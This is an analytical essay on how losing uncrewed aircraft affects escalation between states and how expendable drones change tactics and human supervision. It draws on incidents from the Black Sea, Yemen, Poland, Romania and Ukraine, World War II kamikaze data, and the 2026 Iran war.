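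In their reported remarks, American leaders focused more on safe flying and the right to use international airspace than on the aircraft having no crew. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would not call the incident an act of war, according to National Review. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, quoted him as saying that "we should investigate this incident and move on". The defense secretary called his Russian counterpart for the first time since October and told him the flights would continue. Russia blamed the American surveillance flights and warned it would respond in kind to further provocations.

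The United States had good reasons to let the matter drop, whatever kind of aircraft it had lost. Russia is a nuclear power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Milley said the aggressive interception was intentional but that it was unclear whether the collision was. The wreck also sank so deep that neither side could easily recover it.

Six months earlier, a Russian fighter had released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the same sea. Britain accepted Russia's explanation of a technical fault and resumed its flights with a fighter escort. Caution towards Russia could therefore explain both responses. But the British crew survived, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the Su-27 had killed someone.

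### The Reapers over Yemen and Iran

The Houthis shot down at least 15 US Reaper drones between October 2023 and late April 2025, according to Good Morning America (2025). Seven of these losses came in less than six weeks and cost over $200 million (Associated Press, *Houthi rebels have shot down 7 US Reaper drones worth $200 million*, 2025).

A government can be vague about lost drones in a way it could hardly be about missing pilots. In ABC News' *US military acknowledges Yemen's Houthi rebels shot down 2 MQ-9 Reaper drones*, a Pentagon spokesman rejected the Houthis' claim to have shot down ten drones but refused to give his own number.

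The United States kept flying the drones and kept bombing. It carried out about 750 strikes in the roughly six weeks after 15 March 2025. It had begun that campaign because of Houthi attacks on shipping, so any retaliation for a particular Reaper would be impossible to identify among the strikes. The Reapers were also finding targets for the strikes, which gave the Houthis a military reason to shoot them down. Yemen is good evidence that a government can tolerate repeated losses of machines, but we can learn little from it about whether those losses would have started a fight in peacetime.

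The same problem affects the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Reapers lost there went down after the war had begun, so their loss could not have started it. *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that an unspecified number of them crashed because their communications link failed.

The war does allow a comparison with the loss of a crewed aircraft. After an F-15E went down over Iran in early April, the United States mounted a rescue that by Trump's count involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. It lost two special operations aircraft worth over $100 million each during the rescue. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, told Task & Purpose in *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* that he would much rather lose drones: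 "Send in the MQ-9s every day, twice on Sunday." Lin-Greenberg's theory is mostly about retaliation, but the rescue shows that a lost crew can also widen a fight without any desire for revenge, because bringing people home can put many more aircraft in danger.

Losing uncrewed aircraft can still weaken a government's position, even when the losses provoke no anger, because the supply of aircraft is limited. The Inquirer reported that American shortages of weapons and munitions had appeared to embolden Iran in its demands over the Strait of Hormuz. The Reapers were only one part of those shortages.

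### Drones between India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones across their border for the first time. India had struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. India then reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones over 36 places in one night, and Pakistan reported shooting down dozens of Indian drones.

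India and Pakistan each called the other's use of drones an act of aggression, even though the aircraft had no crews. India said Pakistan was probably trying to test Indian air defences. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and later that day they agreed to a ceasefire.

The drones didn't prevent escalation, since the attacks on air bases followed within two days. The evidence that they caused it is weaker, because the crisis had opened with missiles and crewed jets, and sending drones may have been a way to keep hitting back at lower risk. Fear of nuclear war and American diplomacy are more likely explanations for the ceasefire than anything about the drones.

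### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, 21 drones entered Poland, most of them from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). Most of the 21 drones were probably Gerberas, which are related to the Shahed and can carry explosives or serve as decoys. Nobody was hurt, but debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house.

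The drones carried no crews, and leaders argued about whether Russia had sent them into Poland deliberately. Poland's foreign minister said that it had. Russia denied targeting Poland, the chief of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming, and Trump said it "could have been a mistake", according to The Kyiv Independent. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the provocation "crosses previous boundaries" but that there was no reason to speak of a state of war, according to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025). Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets any member do so when it feels threatened. NATO then set up an air defence mission called Eastern Sentry.

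Later that month three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO intercepted them but didn't try to shoot them down. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* presents this contrast as part of a general pattern in which drones and crewed aircraft provoke different reactions. The pattern may be real, but the two incidents also differed in other ways. The MiGs were passing through on their way to Kaliningrad, while the drones were flying inland and might have been about to explode. Tusk drew a similar contrast when he said Poland would certainly shoot down objects that violated its territory, but that one should "think twice" about Russian jets near a Polish drilling platform. But The Financial Express reported that those jets were outside Polish waters. Estonia also requested Article 4 consultations, so the crewed and uncrewed incursions got the same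 diplomatic response.

Eight days after the Polish incident, Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki (2025), in *Russia's drone incursions*, warned that a weak response would embolden Russia.

### More incursions in 2026

Drones entered NATO territory more often afterwards. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in all of 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 up to 21 May, more than four times as many per month. This increase is poor evidence that Russia was exploiting NATO's restraint, because some of the drones were Ukrainian. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* reports that Russian jamming was increasingly diverting Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian ports and refineries.

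On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down one such drone over Estonia with a single missile. The drone had come from Russian airspace, but the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes it as probably Ukrainian. A NATO pilot had apparently destroyed a friendly country's aircraft. Nobody died, but it would have been a disaster if the aircraft had carried a crew.

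The absence of a crew did less to calm domestic politics. In Latvia, Prime Minister Evika Siliņa fired the defence minister over the handling of stray drones. The minister's party left the coalition, and Siliņa had to resign, according to DW (2026). Leaders who saw this government fall may feel pressure to shoot drones down sooner.

On 29 May, a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, in eastern Romania, and injured two people. It was a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, and Romanian authorities thought it was part of an attack on Ukrainian ports. DroneXL (2026) reported that two F-16s and a helicopter were in the air with permission to fire but did not fire. Romania's president called it the most serious incident on national territory since the full-scale invasion. His government summoned the Russian ambassador, asked allies to speed up deliveries of anti-drone equipment,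 and closed the Russian consulate in Constanța. President Putin suggested that the drone might have been Ukrainian, according to JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026).

Whether the aircraft had a pilot made no difference to people in the apartment building in Galați, but the lack of one probably made it easier for governments to treat the strike as an accident. Small Wars Journal's *A Russian Drone Hit a Romanian Apartment Building. Now What?* (2026) notes that drone fragments had landed in Romania 47 times since 2022, and that NATO had consistently treated these incidents as spillover from the war in Ukraine. Few governments would accept that explanation for 47 crewed bombers. But nobody died in Galați, and NATO has avoided fighting Russia throughout the war, so a restrained response was likely anyway.

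Shooting drones down is also getting cheaper. Romania has bought MEROPS, a system that launches small, fairly inexpensive drones to intercept Shaheds (Fortune, 2026). Along the Mexican border, American forces shot down more than 300 drones that they attributed to drug cartels between January and early September 2026, 100 of them in August (Nwafor, 2026, *US shoots down over 300 cartel drones along Mexico border*). It is hard to imagine any force shooting down crewed aircraft at that rate outside a war, although cartels are not states and have no air forces to retaliate with.

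### Comparisons with crewed aircraft

A few older incidents show how governments reacted when they did lose a crewed aircraft:

| Incident | Crew deaths | Response of the side that lost the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea shoots down an American reconnaissance plane, 1969 | 31 | Large military mobilisation, but no strike |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | No crew | None visible |
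| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | 1 | Airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
| Syria shoots down an Israeli F-16, February 2018 | 0 | Strikes that reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences |
| Iran shoots down an American Global Hawk, June 2019 | No crew | Cancelled strike, cyberattack and sanctions |

The two Turkish shootdowns come closest to an experiment, because they involved the same countries and happened only a month apart. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone. Lin-Greenberg counts Russian strikes after the loss of the jet as retaliation, but Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria, so some of those strikes might have happened anyway. The jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in a few weeks, and Russia may have been less patient by then.

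The Israeli case fits the surveys in which people wanted a harsher response to an attack on a crewed aircraft even if the pilot survived. However, the fighting that day began when an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and sent jets to attack its control vehicle in Syria, and Syria then hit one of the jets. Iran did not respond strongly to the loss of its drone, but sending it set off the fighting in which Israel lost an F-16 and Syria lost much of its air defences.

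A crew's death does not always lead to retaliation. After North Korea killed 31 Americans in the 1969 shootdown, President Nixon considered strikes but decided against them.

### Whether restraint outweighs the extra incidents

These cases support two readings. One is that states tolerate attacks on uncrewed aircraft when they would have retaliated for attacks on crewed ones. Trump's explanation in 2019 and Russia's silence in October 2015 fit this well. The other is that states shoot down uncrewed aircraft and send them across borders more often because they are cheap, so the total risk rises even if each incident is less dangerous. Iran's choice of target in 2019 and the steady losses over Yemen fit this.

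Both claims can be true, and Lin-Greenberg himself describes an "escalation control effect" and a "moral hazard effect", according to *The Remote Revolution*, Vercesi's (2026) report on one of his talks. Alnajar, who reviewed Lin-Greenberg's book, objects that he never combines the two effects to judge overall violence. The earlier estimate from answers to his survey suggested that extra shootdowns could outweigh milder retaliation, but nobody has reliable figures from real crises.

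Counting past crises won't easily show whether losing a drone is less likely to lead to strikes than losing a crewed aircraft, because governments choose where to send drones and may choose missions that matter less. Suppose that losing any aircraft, crewed or not, leads to strikes 5% of the time in a minor dispute and 40% of the time in a major one. If 80% of drone losses happen in minor disputes and 80% of crewed losses happen in major ones, strikes will follow 12% of drone losses and 33% of crewed losses. Drones would seem to cut the risk by almost two-thirds, even though the type of aircraft made no difference.

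Lin-Greenberg replies that states also use drones when the stakes are high. China flies them over contested waters, and the United States has sent them to the Baltics. He adds that a government can't reserve drones for safe situations, because its rival also decides whether to escalate. These points are a fair answer to the claim that drones fly only on trivial missions, but they don't show that drones and crewed aircraft are used in equally dangerous disputes, which a comparison of the two rates requires.

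Governments may also send drones where they would otherwise have sent nobody. In October 2015 the think tank CNAS ran a two-day wargame with experts from several countries and found that drones gave the players military options where they might otherwise have lacked the will or resources to act. In such cases, the loss of a drone should be compared with no incident at all rather than with the loss of a crew, so a mild reaction does not show that using a drone made conflict less likely. The comparison with a lost crew is better supported in the 2019 crisis than in most cases because, if Iran's account is right, the United States had a crewed P-8 in the same area and so was willing to risk people there. It would probably not have kept pilots circling slowly within range of Houthi missiles for a year and a half.

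The record of incidents is biased in both directions. Governments can keep quiet about a lost drone, so some losses that caused no trouble are never counted, which makes drones look more dangerous than they are. Historians tend to treat a drone incident that leads to war as part of the war, which has the opposite effect. A fairer test would compare crewed and uncrewed flights along the same borders in the same years, including flights without incidents. Air forces have those records but rarely publish them.

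### What remotely piloted aircraft leave open

Most of the aircraft whose loss caused these crises, including the Global Hawk and the Reapers, were remotely piloted. The Shahed-type drones over Poland and Romania, by contrast, generally fly a route set before launch, and jamming can push them off it. These incursions offer some evidence of how governments behave when they can't tell whether a drone was sent across the border deliberately or strayed. In Poland's case, there was a long argument about intent and a limited response.

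None of these cases is known to have depended on software deciding for itself whether to cross a border, dodge an interceptor or open fire. They also don't show what happens when a program gives little weight to its own survival. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that what will happen as drones become more autonomous is still an open question.

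## What combat shows about tactics and supervision when losses are expected

The clearest example of attackers who did not expect to return is the Japanese kamikaze attacks of the Second World War. In October 1944 Japanese pilots began deliberately crashing their aircraft into American and other Allied ships. The first attacks used ordinary Zero fighters carrying bombs, so comparing them with Japan's conventional raids gives some idea of what accepting certain loss achieves by itself. That effect is harder to isolate in today's wars, because low prices and large numbers have changed tactics at the same time.

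### Suicide attacks in 1944 and 1945

Japan adopted suicide attacks when ordinary missions had become almost as deadly. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, it lost 65% of the aircraft it sent to attack American ships. At that rate, a pilot had about a 4% chance of surviving three such missions. The Center for Naval Analyses' 1970 study *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* concludes that even conventional missions had come to look like one-way trips. In the attack model's terms, a surviving pilot had very little continuation value.

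The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) gives results for the Japanese aircraft that came within range of ships' guns between October 1944 and April 1945:

| | Suicide aircraft | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Came within range | 784 | 2,152 |
| Hits on ships | 216 | 58 |
| Hits per aircraft | 27% | 2.7% |
| Aircraft lost per hit | 3.6 | 6.1 |

Japan lost fewer suicide aircraft than other aircraft for each hit, even though it lost every suicide aircraft in the table and only 17% of the others. The tenfold difference in hit rates probably overstates the advantage, because some of the other aircraft were only scouting or harassing the ships. The table also leaves out aircraft that American fighters shot down on the way. Counting those, Japan used 2,550 aircraft in suicide attacks to score 474 hits, about 5.4 per hit. Even so, the Center for Naval Analyses estimates that suicide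 aircraft were 7 to 10 times as effective per sortie as conventional attackers.

A kamikaze pilot could keep steering until impact, and gunfire no longer frightened attackers away. In April 1945, U.S. Navy analysts wrote that anti-aircraft fire had previously driven off a large share of potential attackers, but that this effect was "inoperative against the suicide plane" (U.S. Navy, 1945). Gunners now had to destroy an aircraft or damage it badly enough to spoil its aim.

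Suicide pilots had good reason to survive until the final dive, and they tried to avoid being shot down on the way to the target. A Japanese manual quoted in the U.S. Navy summary advised them to take detours around American fighters, use cloud and sun as cover, and manoeuvre to avoid gunfire during the attack. In practice they flew very high or very low, often approached over land, where radar worked badly, and increasingly attacked at dawn and dusk. A one-way drone also needs to survive until its final dive.

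The Americans adapted in several ways. They stationed destroyers with radar around Okinawa to give early warning, replaced many of the bombers on their carriers with fighters, and attacked Japanese airfields. The Center for Naval Analyses estimates how the suicide attacks fared in the two main campaigns:

| | Philippines, 1944–45 | Okinawa, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide sorties | 650 | 1,900 |
| Share of attackers that fighters shot down | 45% | 50% |
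| Share of the remainder that guns stopped or that missed | 46% | 68% |
| Share of all sorties that hit or caused damage | 27% | 15% |

Better defence was only part of the reason for the decline. Pilots trained solely for suicide missions had flown just 30 to 50 hours, and many flew slow training aircraft. The short training saved resources, but it also led pilots to attack less valuable targets. At Okinawa they tended to attack the first large ship they saw, which was often one of the radar destroyers. The share of attackers that went for aircraft carriers fell from 15% in the Philippines to 3%.

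The total damage still rose, because Japan sent almost three times as many aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet*, suicide attacks in the Okinawa campaign sank 26 ships and killed at least 3,389 Americans. But none of the ships was larger than a destroyer, and Japan lost the island.

### Small drones and bombers in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use huge numbers of small attack drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. They cost about $300 to $500 each, and Ukraine was reportedly using more than 5,000 a day by early 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet*. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who volunteered with a Ukrainian drone team, published figures that year on how the drones performed. The warhead went off on the target in 43% of sorties, or 20–30% if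 missions cancelled before launch count as failures. Enemy jamming defeated 31% of sorties, and a quarter of the drones developed faults while the team was preparing them.

Willingness to lose drones doesn't prevent jamming or radio faults, but sending more drones makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each drone has an independent 43% chance of success, five drones have a 94% chance of at least one success. Persistent jamming would lower that chance.

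Ukraine's larger bomber drones show that survival can still be valuable to a force that expects heavy losses. The Vampire drops bombs at night and flies home. It cost about $8,500 in 2025 and reportedly averaged 69 sorties before it was lost, or about $123 per sortie of three or four bombs. A $500 one-way drone with a 43% success rate costs about $1,160 for each explosion on target. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because bombs can miss, but the gap is large enough to suggest that flying home is worthwhile when an aircraft has a good chance of surviving the trip, as the attack model predicts.

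### Saturation, decoys and interceptors

At long range, Russia relies on saturation, sending more drones than Ukraine's defences can stop. It launched 6,421 in November 2026 and Ukraine destroyed about 82% of them, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that compiles the two armies' figures. That leaves more than 1,100, although not all of them will have hit anything. Russia said it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month. These totals call for some caution because the newsletter also lists more Russian missiles destroyed than launched.

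A basic Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000, according to Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. At $25,000 each and with 82% shot down, Russia would spend about $140,000 for every drone that got through. Western interceptor missiles cost from $450,000 to about $3.7 million each. Russia's cost advantage is probably smaller than these figures imply, because 44% of the November drones were jet-powered and are likely to have cost more. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his forces were shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones but that the remaining 20% were still "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

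Both sides also send decoys, which are most useful when the enemy shoots at them. Kasapoğlu reports that Russia launched more than 8,000 drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Ukraine mixed decoys with armed drones in its attacks on Moscow that June.

Ukraine has answered with cheap expendable weapons of its own. Its interceptor drones usually chase an incoming drone and strike it from behind. In December 2026 Ukraine said that an AI-guided interceptor had instead brought down a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on (Laichter, 2026, *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*). Falco may have benefited in 2020 from a simulator that didn't penalise collisions, but a one-way interceptor has no need to avoid them. It also doesn't have to be faster than its target if it attacks head-on. This was a single success, and nobody can judge how often the tactic works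 unless Ukraine also publishes the misses.

### Ground robots and naval drones

Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and fight in places where infantry would probably be killed. In late 2025 Ukrainian robots held a frontline position for 45 days, according to *Human vs. Machine: Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, an article in the American national security publication The Cipher Brief. People controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. Some robots carry explosives into Russian positions and detonate. In April 2026 Ukrainian units reportedly captured a position using only aerial drones and ground robots.

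The Ukrainian General Staff says ground robots can reduce casualties by up to 30%, but it has an interest in promoting them, and "up to" could cover much smaller reductions. The benefit comes mainly from having nobody aboard, so a supply robot would protect soldiers just as well if its operator tried hard to bring it home.

Ukraine began attacking Russian warships in October 2022 with small uncrewed boats carrying a camera, a satellite link and explosives. It accepted the loss of every boat that attacked, but kept people in control of the attack. These attacks forced the Russian fleet onto the defensive. By 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or damaged roughly 30% of the naval forces based around Russia's Black Sea Fleet, though not all of them with drones. Kasapoğlu attributes the boats' success more to their communications than to their hulls, because people ashore could steer them throughout the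 attack and respond to what the enemy did.

### Acceptance of loss or low price

Saturation and the use of decoys depend mostly on price and numbers. If a Shahed cost $3 million instead of $25,000, Russia could hardly afford to launch 6,421 in a month, but it could still program one to fly into a power station. Steering into the target depends on accepting loss, and the Japanese did it with expensive combat aircraft.

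An army can accept heavy losses of soldiers as well as machines. Russia also sends groups of two to five soldiers on foot towards Ukrainian lines, or has infantry rush forward on motorcycles and golf carts. A few find gaps in the defences, and others follow them through. Like the drone attacks, these assaults rely on some attackers getting through, but far more people are killed or wounded. Inside Unmanned Systems gives an alleged average of 1,000 Russian casualties a day.

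### Whether operators out of danger hold their fire

The identification model predicts that operators can wait before attacking a target that does not put their own lives at risk. No published study appears to compare how long drone crews and soldiers under fire in Ukraine take to identify targets. The evidence on restraint is therefore indirect, and some of it is very discouraging.

According to Kasapoğlu, Ukrainians told Hudson Institute researchers that Russian forces were training drone pilots by having them hunt civilians in Kherson. This account comes from one side in the war, but the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reached a similar conclusion. In May 2025 it found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on live video, more clearly than most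 gunners can, and were in no danger from them, so neither fear nor poor visibility can explain many of these killings. In the model's terms, the pilots gave almost no weight to the harm of killing an innocent.

The drone attacks in Kherson show that being physically safe doesn't make an operator careful, but they can't show whether it helps operators who are trying to obey the law, which is the more useful question for Arkin's argument.

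Drone crews are not always safe. Russia's Rubicon unit specialises in hunting them, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. The person on the screen may pose no threat to the crew, but another drone could be looking for the crew, which gives them a reason to finish quickly and move.

The drone itself also limits how long its pilot can wait. A small one-way drone has a short battery life. Some are steered through a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming but prevents a second approach if the pilot breaks off the first, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. An unsure pilot must therefore often attack or lose the drone for nothing, while the crew of a reusable bomber can bring it home with its bombs still aboard. Making a weapon expendable may thus weaken restraint in one respect, even though its loss matters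 less.

Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. Aerial drones then guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that a robot probably couldn't take prisoners. But people watching through the cameras recognised the surrender, so we learn little from it about whether software could do the same. The brigade also publicised the surrender because it went well, and would have been much less likely to announce one that an operator had missed or ignored.

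### How much one person supervises

Flying drones and selecting targets require very different amounts of work from supervisors. Most small drones still need a pilot each. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainian operators and an Estonian drone unit made 30 simulated strikes in 12 hours and knocked out 17 armoured vehicles, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. That is at most three strikes per Ukrainian operator in half a day, which leaves time to think. The difficulty is the supply of trained pilots, because if destroying a tank takes 30 drones, a pilot has to fly each of them.

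Target selection can move much faster. Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and other cameras and can flag up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. If ten reviewers were always on duty, each would have a little over eight minutes per target. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted reviewers may start to "rubber-stamp" the software's suggestions, and recommends treating an approval rate close to 100% as a danger sign. The risk is plausible, but The Cipher Brief doesn't give the number of reviewers or their approval rate, so it is unclear how often this happens in Ukraine.

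What people actually check depends on the weapon:

| System | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | Choose the target on video and usually steer | Sometimes steers the final approach |
| Avengers | Confirm targets and assign weapons | Flags possible targets |
| Octopus interceptor | Set rules in advance and supervise | Detects and attacks each incoming drone |
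| Some new Russian long-range designs | Decide to launch | Can find, select and strike a target |

The Octopus interceptor doesn't need a person to approve each attack, because waiting for approval could let a drone reach a city. A mistake is also less likely to kill anyone directly when the target has no crew, although the interceptor could still hit a friendly aircraft.

Final guidance spread because of jamming. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2024) describes watching a Ukrainian developer demonstrate it. The pilot selected a target and let go of the controls, and the drone flew into it. The software only kept a patch of pixels in the centre of the picture. It continued an attack that a person had chosen, but it could not detect that a soldier had put up his hands.

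Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a weekly newsletter. Some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator, though the newsletter does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Analysts suspect that Russia has been flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down, partly to train and calibrate these systems. If so, Russia is accepting extra losses to collect data. Full autonomy was still rare in the systems The Cipher Brief surveyed earlier that year, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of drones that use final guidance.

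Supervision also depends on the communications provider. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX, affected Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska's issue for 7–13 November. Such failures give an army a strong reason to buy weapons that work without a link, which are also the hardest to recall.

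### One-way drones in the war with Iran

The United States was late to adopt one-way attack drones. CENTCOM announced its first squadron of them in December 2025 (*U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East*, 2025). The squadron used its LUCAS drones in combat on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran (Simkins, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, 2026). In July, the United States used one-way drones again and added one-way sea drones for the first time (CNN, *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes*, 2026).

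Almost nothing is known about how well the drones worked. Admiral Cooper said his forces had launched "countless" one-way drones, but Central Command declined to answer more detailed questions from Aerospace America. A LUCAS typically carries about 18 kilograms of explosives, far less than a large missile. DefenseScoop lists autonomy, resistance to jamming and swarming among its features, without saying which ones American forces used. The war was a fairly easy test in one respect. TechSpot reported no meaningful jamming of satellite navigation in the Middle East, whereas American officers expect a great deal of it in a war with China.

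More is known about the effect of Iran's drones. The United States and its partners fired over 1,700 Patriot missiles in the first 16 days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A Patriot costs about $3.4 million and an Iranian drone about $35,000, so one missile costs as much as 97 drones. Many of the Patriots must have been aimed at Iranian missiles, so the total cost of the Patriots would exaggerate what the drones achieved. Still, CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* concludes that the drones let Iran keep up the pressure cheaply while saving its better missiles for selected targets. This advantage again comes from price and numbers, because Patriots are just as expendable as the drones but cost far more to replace.

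The United States also took heavy risks with reusable drones. By May, drones made up 25 of the 42 American aircraft lost or damaged (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*). The total for all aircraft reached 81 by October (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*). General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, nevertheless called the Reaper drone "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war (The Jerusalem Post, *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*). Commanders evidently thought the Reaper's work justified the losses.

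### The case that small drones have not transformed war

Layton Mandle, a researcher at the US Army War College, thinks enthusiasts have exaggerated the importance of small drones. In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2026), he argues that the drones have not changed the outcome of wars, that countermeasures are catching up with them, and that they still depend on people. In Ukraine, he writes, small attack drones destroy only 10–15% of vehicles and usually strike vehicles that a mine or missile has already stopped.

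That figure looks out of date. According to Kasapoğlu, small attack drones and drone-dropped munitions hit about 40% of combat-damaged vehicles in 2024 and reportedly 60–70% by early 2025. Damage is a looser standard than destruction, which may explain some of the difference. But Mandle's article, published in August 2026, still refers to peace talks that analysts expected in 2025, so much of its evidence probably comes from earlier in the war.

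His claim about outcomes is harder to settle. The best counterexample is the Black Sea, where Ukraine, after losing nearly all its navy, stopped a much stronger Russian fleet from moving freely and protected its own sea trade. Ukraine's long-range attacks may be another. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) estimates that they affected around 60% of Russia's oil refining capacity that month, although "affected" could mean anything from a brief shutdown to lasting damage, and Militarnyi is a Ukrainian publication. But neither side has won the war on land with drones.

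Mandle is right that countermeasures have improved, but so have the drones. Ukraine intercepts a high proportion of Russian drones, yet hundreds still get through each month, and some of the most promising countermeasures are expendable drones too. *Clear Warning*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that allied air defences were still inadequate after the allies had spent years watching the war in Ukraine. CFR treats the Iran war as clear evidence of an era of "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. Both sides' behaviour in that war supports this, but widespread use of a weapon is weak evidence that it decides wars.

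Mandle's argument is strongest on personnel. According to Kryzhanivska, Ukraine planned to spend about €30 billion on 9 million drones in 2026, but The Cipher Brief reports that its frontline units were at only 50–60% of their authorised strength. Drones make up for some of that shortage, but they need pilots, technicians and people to launch them. Mandle accepts that fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary, because they would need fewer operators and could act too fast for human-controlled defences. Such swarms would also be a real test of software's own-loss weight, because in most of the attacks in Ukraine a person has decided when to sacrifice the drone, either at the controls or before launch.
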